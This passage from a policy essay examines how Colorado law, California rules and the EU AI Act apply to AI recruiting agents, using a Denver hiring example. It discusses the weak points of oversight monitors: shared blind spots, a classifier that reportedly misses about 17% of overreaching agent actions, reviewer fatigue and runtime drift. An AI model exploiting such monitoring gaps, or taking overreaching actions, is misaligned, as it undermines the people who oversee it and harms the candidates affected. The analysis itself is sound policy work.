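Those three people would find that only about one flag in 14 was justified. After a few weeks, they might start dismissing flags by habit, the opposite of automation bias. They would see the fifth wrong action only if it turned up in a random sample. Real monitors have similar gaps. Anthropic built a classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and reported that it missed about 17% of the overreaching actions in a small test set.

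A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and so it too may accept "no evidence of commercial projects" without opening the portfolio. Using a model from another company may reduce this risk but won't remove it if the monitor reads only the agent's file. A monitor that can open the original profile is a better check.

Colorado bans AI assistance in a review that a rejected person has requested, and this is especially demanding when the review covers an agent's work. The log of one search may run to thousands of entries, and a reviewer would have to find those about the designer without an AI summary, though an ordinary keyword search should still be acceptable. The firm can make the reviewer's work much easier by having the agent file its records by person from the start. Because these records would exist before anyone asked for a review, they are hard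 to describe as assistance with it. The reviewer should not see the agent's summaries and opinions, however, until after reading the originals.

The ban seems right for that review, because someone whom a machine has passed over is asking for a person's judgement. It would make little sense for everyday monitoring, where most actions would go unchecked without AI. Neither California's test nor Article 14 prohibits using AI this way, although a recruiter in California who only accepts an AI monitor's verdict has not analysed anything. AI can reasonably choose which cases people examine, alongside a random sample, as long as people reach the conclusions.

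### Do agents need their own rules?

The case for leaving the laws alone is that they apply based on what happens to people, not how the software is designed. The designer lost a chance at a job, and under Colorado's act it makes no difference whether one score or 700 small steps caused this. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* similarly states that the AI Act has no separate category for agents but that its existing definitions are enough to cover them. The Act's transparency rules have also applied since August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people.

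*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that lawmakers chose not to create a separate category for agents so that they would not have to revise the definitions whenever the technology changed. A separate category would also encourage evasion. If the rules for agents were stricter than those for other software, a company could divide its recruiting agent into five separate tools and claim to have no agent.

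Two shorter analyses agree that existing rules apply to AI agents. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* says that agents are subject to the GDPR and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, an agent's autonomy can change which controls are reasonable, but the company remains responsible. In AAIF's example, a payment takes seconds, but the company may later have to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The Denver firm should be able to answer the same questions about each person its agent passed over.

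Gardhouse and Oueslati disagree. They argue that the AI Act was not written with agents in mind, and they identify critical gaps in how it deals with performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Analysts who accept the Act's definitions also find that detail is missing. In a summary of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Adam Leon Smith lists problems that the draft technical standards only partially address, including human oversight, transparency when several parties' systems act in a chain, and drift in an agent's behaviour while it is running. The paper used working drafts from January 2026, so later versions may address these problems more fully. Drift is a problem for Article 14 because a provider might test oversight thoroughly before the sale, but the agent might behave differently after six months of use.

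*Article 14 at runtime* proposes requiring companies to show evidence of oversight for each action, not just for each model. That standard works well for logs, which are inexpensive to keep, but poorly for human review, because people's attention is limited. Evidence about each action also wouldn't have revealed either of the harms in Denver. The people who replied late lost out through a series of actions that were each acceptable, and the designer lost out because of an action that was never taken.

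The definitions in Colorado and the EU are probably wide enough to cover AI agents, and regulators could fill most of the remaining gaps without new legislation. They could specify when passing someone over counts as a decision, and require companies to record the people an agent assessed but took no action on. Colorado's act already lets the attorney general adopt illustrative examples and "objective indicators" of material influence. An example of an agent that never messages a candidate would help employers more than another example about a score.

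People would still depend on the company's honesty under such a rule. The designer can't ask for a review until the firm tells her that its agent assessed her, and if it doesn't, she has no refusal letter to make her suspicious.
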